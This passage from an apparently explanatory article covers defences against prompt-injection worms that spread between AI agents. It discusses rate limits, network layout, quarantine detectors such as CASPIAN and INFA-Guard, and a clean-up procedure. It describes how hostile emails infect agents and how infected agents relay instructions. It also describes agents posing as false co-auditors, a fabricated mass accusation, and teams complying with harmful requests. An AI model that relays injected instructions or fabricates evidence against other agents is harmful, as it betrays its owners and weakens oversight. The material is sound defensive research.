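A rate limit gives defenders more time to clean infected agents between rounds of infection. Suppose defenders find and clean 5% of infected agents every five minutes. If agents can contact five peers every five minutes, *c* is 5%. If they have to wait an hour, defenders get 12 rounds of cleaning, and *c* rises to 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With a wait of two hours and 20 minutes, it reaches 76%, enough to end an outbreak with AgentWorm's success rate.

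Few companies could work with agents that wait two hours to answer one another, but the wait can be limited to new contacts. The coding agent can exchange messages freely with the mail reader, which it works with every day, and wait only before writing to an agent it has never contacted. This slows a worm more than it slows ordinary work, because a worm relies more on new contacts.

The harness can also stop an agent from repeating a request that the recipient has refused. AgentWorm had up to three attempts at each target. Its first attempt succeeded in 46% of trials on average, so allowing only one attempt would lower the expected total after three hops from 45 agents to 21.

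Limits should count what each sender causes other agents to do. The relay on Microsoft's platform used up its victims' allowances instead, which may have kept them from their owners' work. An attacker could therefore disable an agent by keeping it busy. The sender's limit should apply to its principal, as with identity, because otherwise the three false co-auditors would have three allowances.

Removing connections between agents has a larger effect. In AgentWorm's projection, when owners cleaned up half of the infected agents, the infection died out with one contact per cycle but persisted with two. In the mind-virus experiments, adoption was also low when the first agent could reach only one other agent.

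The average number of connections can mislead, however. Take a coordinating agent connected to 25 workers that have no connections to one another. On average, each of the 26 agents has fewer than two connections. But an infected coordinator infects 25*p* workers, and each infected worker infects the coordinator with probability *p*. The formula for ρ in the first section then gives

ρ = √(25*p* × *p*) = 5*p*

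In a company where cleaned agents can be infected again, this star helps the worm as much as a network in which every agent has five contacts. The company should give the coordinator the strictest checks and clean it first.

No single layout of agents is safest for everything. *Architecture matters for multi agent security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turned three tests of harmful requests into tasks for teams of agents and varied the roles, connections and memory across six models. The safest pattern of connections in one environment was the riskiest in another. The tests measured whether the teams carried out harmful requests, not how far an infection spreads. A company that removes connections to slow a worm should still check whether the new layout makes its agents more likely to comply with a harmful request, for instance because each agent now sees only a fragment of it.

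### Quarantine

When an agent looks infected, the harness can isolate it while someone investigates by stopping its messages, blocking its writes to shared folders and suspending its credentials. The harness should also hold any unread messages the agent has sent, and save the agent's context and notes as evidence.

Yang and colleagues describe several kinds of research system that could trigger or replace such a step. SAIGuard predicts how a message would change the receiving agent's state and can intercept it before delivery. Others, such as BlindGuard and GUARDIAN, analyse communication patterns to find suspicious agents. ResMAS changes the connections between agents before they start work. According to the survey, an observer who sees the whole network may have only coarse records, while one placed beside a single agent sees that agent's neighbours in detail but little else. Blocking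 an instruction on one route is also little evidence that it has been contained if it can spread by another, such as shared files that a message filter doesn't cover.

The main drawback is false alarms. If the company's agents do 400 jobs a day and a detector wrongly flags 5% of them, it will raise 20 false alarms. Investigating each one for half an hour would take ten hours of staff time a day. As a lighter first response, the company could hold only the flagged agent's messages to new contacts and let it finish its current task. It could then fully quarantine the agent if there were a second warning sign, such as an attempt to change a stored rule.

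Suspicion can also make agents less useful to one another, as Peigné and colleagues found with some of the models in their simulated laboratory. Their defences applied to every agent in the team, whereas quarantine in the harness affects only the agents it isolates.

Quarantine also has to isolate the right agent. In CASPIAN's best setting, its top suspect was the real source of an attack 86% of the time. CASPIAN correctly identified the main relay, the agent that did most to pass the attack on, 65% to 73% of the time. A company that isolates only the top suspect would therefore fairly often leave the source or the main relay running.

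Other agents' reports are even weaker grounds for quarantine. The false accusation on Microsoft's platform had 42 participants and included fabricated evidence, and it looked much like the genuine warnings that cautious agents posted. If enough complaints led to automatic quarantine, an attacker could have honest agents removed one after another. A complaint should lead someone to check the harness's records, and the number of agents repeating it shouldn't count as evidence.

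The right treatment for a dangerous agent depends on how it became dangerous. *INFA-Guard* (2026) distinguishes attacking agents from those they have infected, blocks the attackers from spreading anything further and restores the infected agents. The platform can return a mail reader that followed a hostile email to its earlier clean state, but it should remove a false co-auditor, which has no such state, and stop its principal from registering another.

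### Clean-up

Stopping the spread doesn't repair what the infection has already changed. Yang and colleagues list where its effects can remain: memories, files, credentials, delegated authority and the sub-agents that infected agents have started. A full clean-up of the three-agent company would go roughly as follows.

1. An engineer uses the provenance records to find every note, report and file that descends from the hostile email.
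2. The harness suspends all the agents that loaded any of them, at the same time. If the engineer cleaned the mail reader on Monday and the coding agent on Tuesday, the coding agent could infect the mail reader again overnight.
3. The company revokes the agents' credentials and any tokens they passed on, and stops their sub-agents.
4. The engineer restores the standing instructions from a signed copy and removes the tainted notes. Where the records are incomplete, it is safer to go back to a backup from before the email and lose some honest notes.
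5. New instances start with empty contexts. Before they reconnect, the engineer compares their files with the approved hashes and checks in a test conversation that they don't repeat the instruction.
6. Someone reviews what the agents did in the meantime, starting with the releases they published.

The last step may take longest, because no change to the company's agents will fix a bad release that a customer has already installed.

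There is little evidence on how well such repairs work. Yang and colleagues examined 44 studies whose main purpose was to evaluate the security of agent teams. Of these, 42 tested attacks or failures, but only 16 of the 42 also tested a defence. In the wider literature, recovery was tested directly less often than prevention or containment. Team membership stayed fixed in 42 of the 44 studies, so those studies can't show whether a quarantined agent's replacement stays clean or whether the attacker comes back under a new name.

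The results are also hard to compare because the thirteen studies that calculated an attack success rate counted different events, such as one message or one whole run. A single rate for the whole run also doesn't distinguish an attack that failed at the first agent from one that infected five agents before a check stopped it. To judge a limit on spread, researchers would have to report how many agents were infected at each hop and how many were infected again after clean-up.
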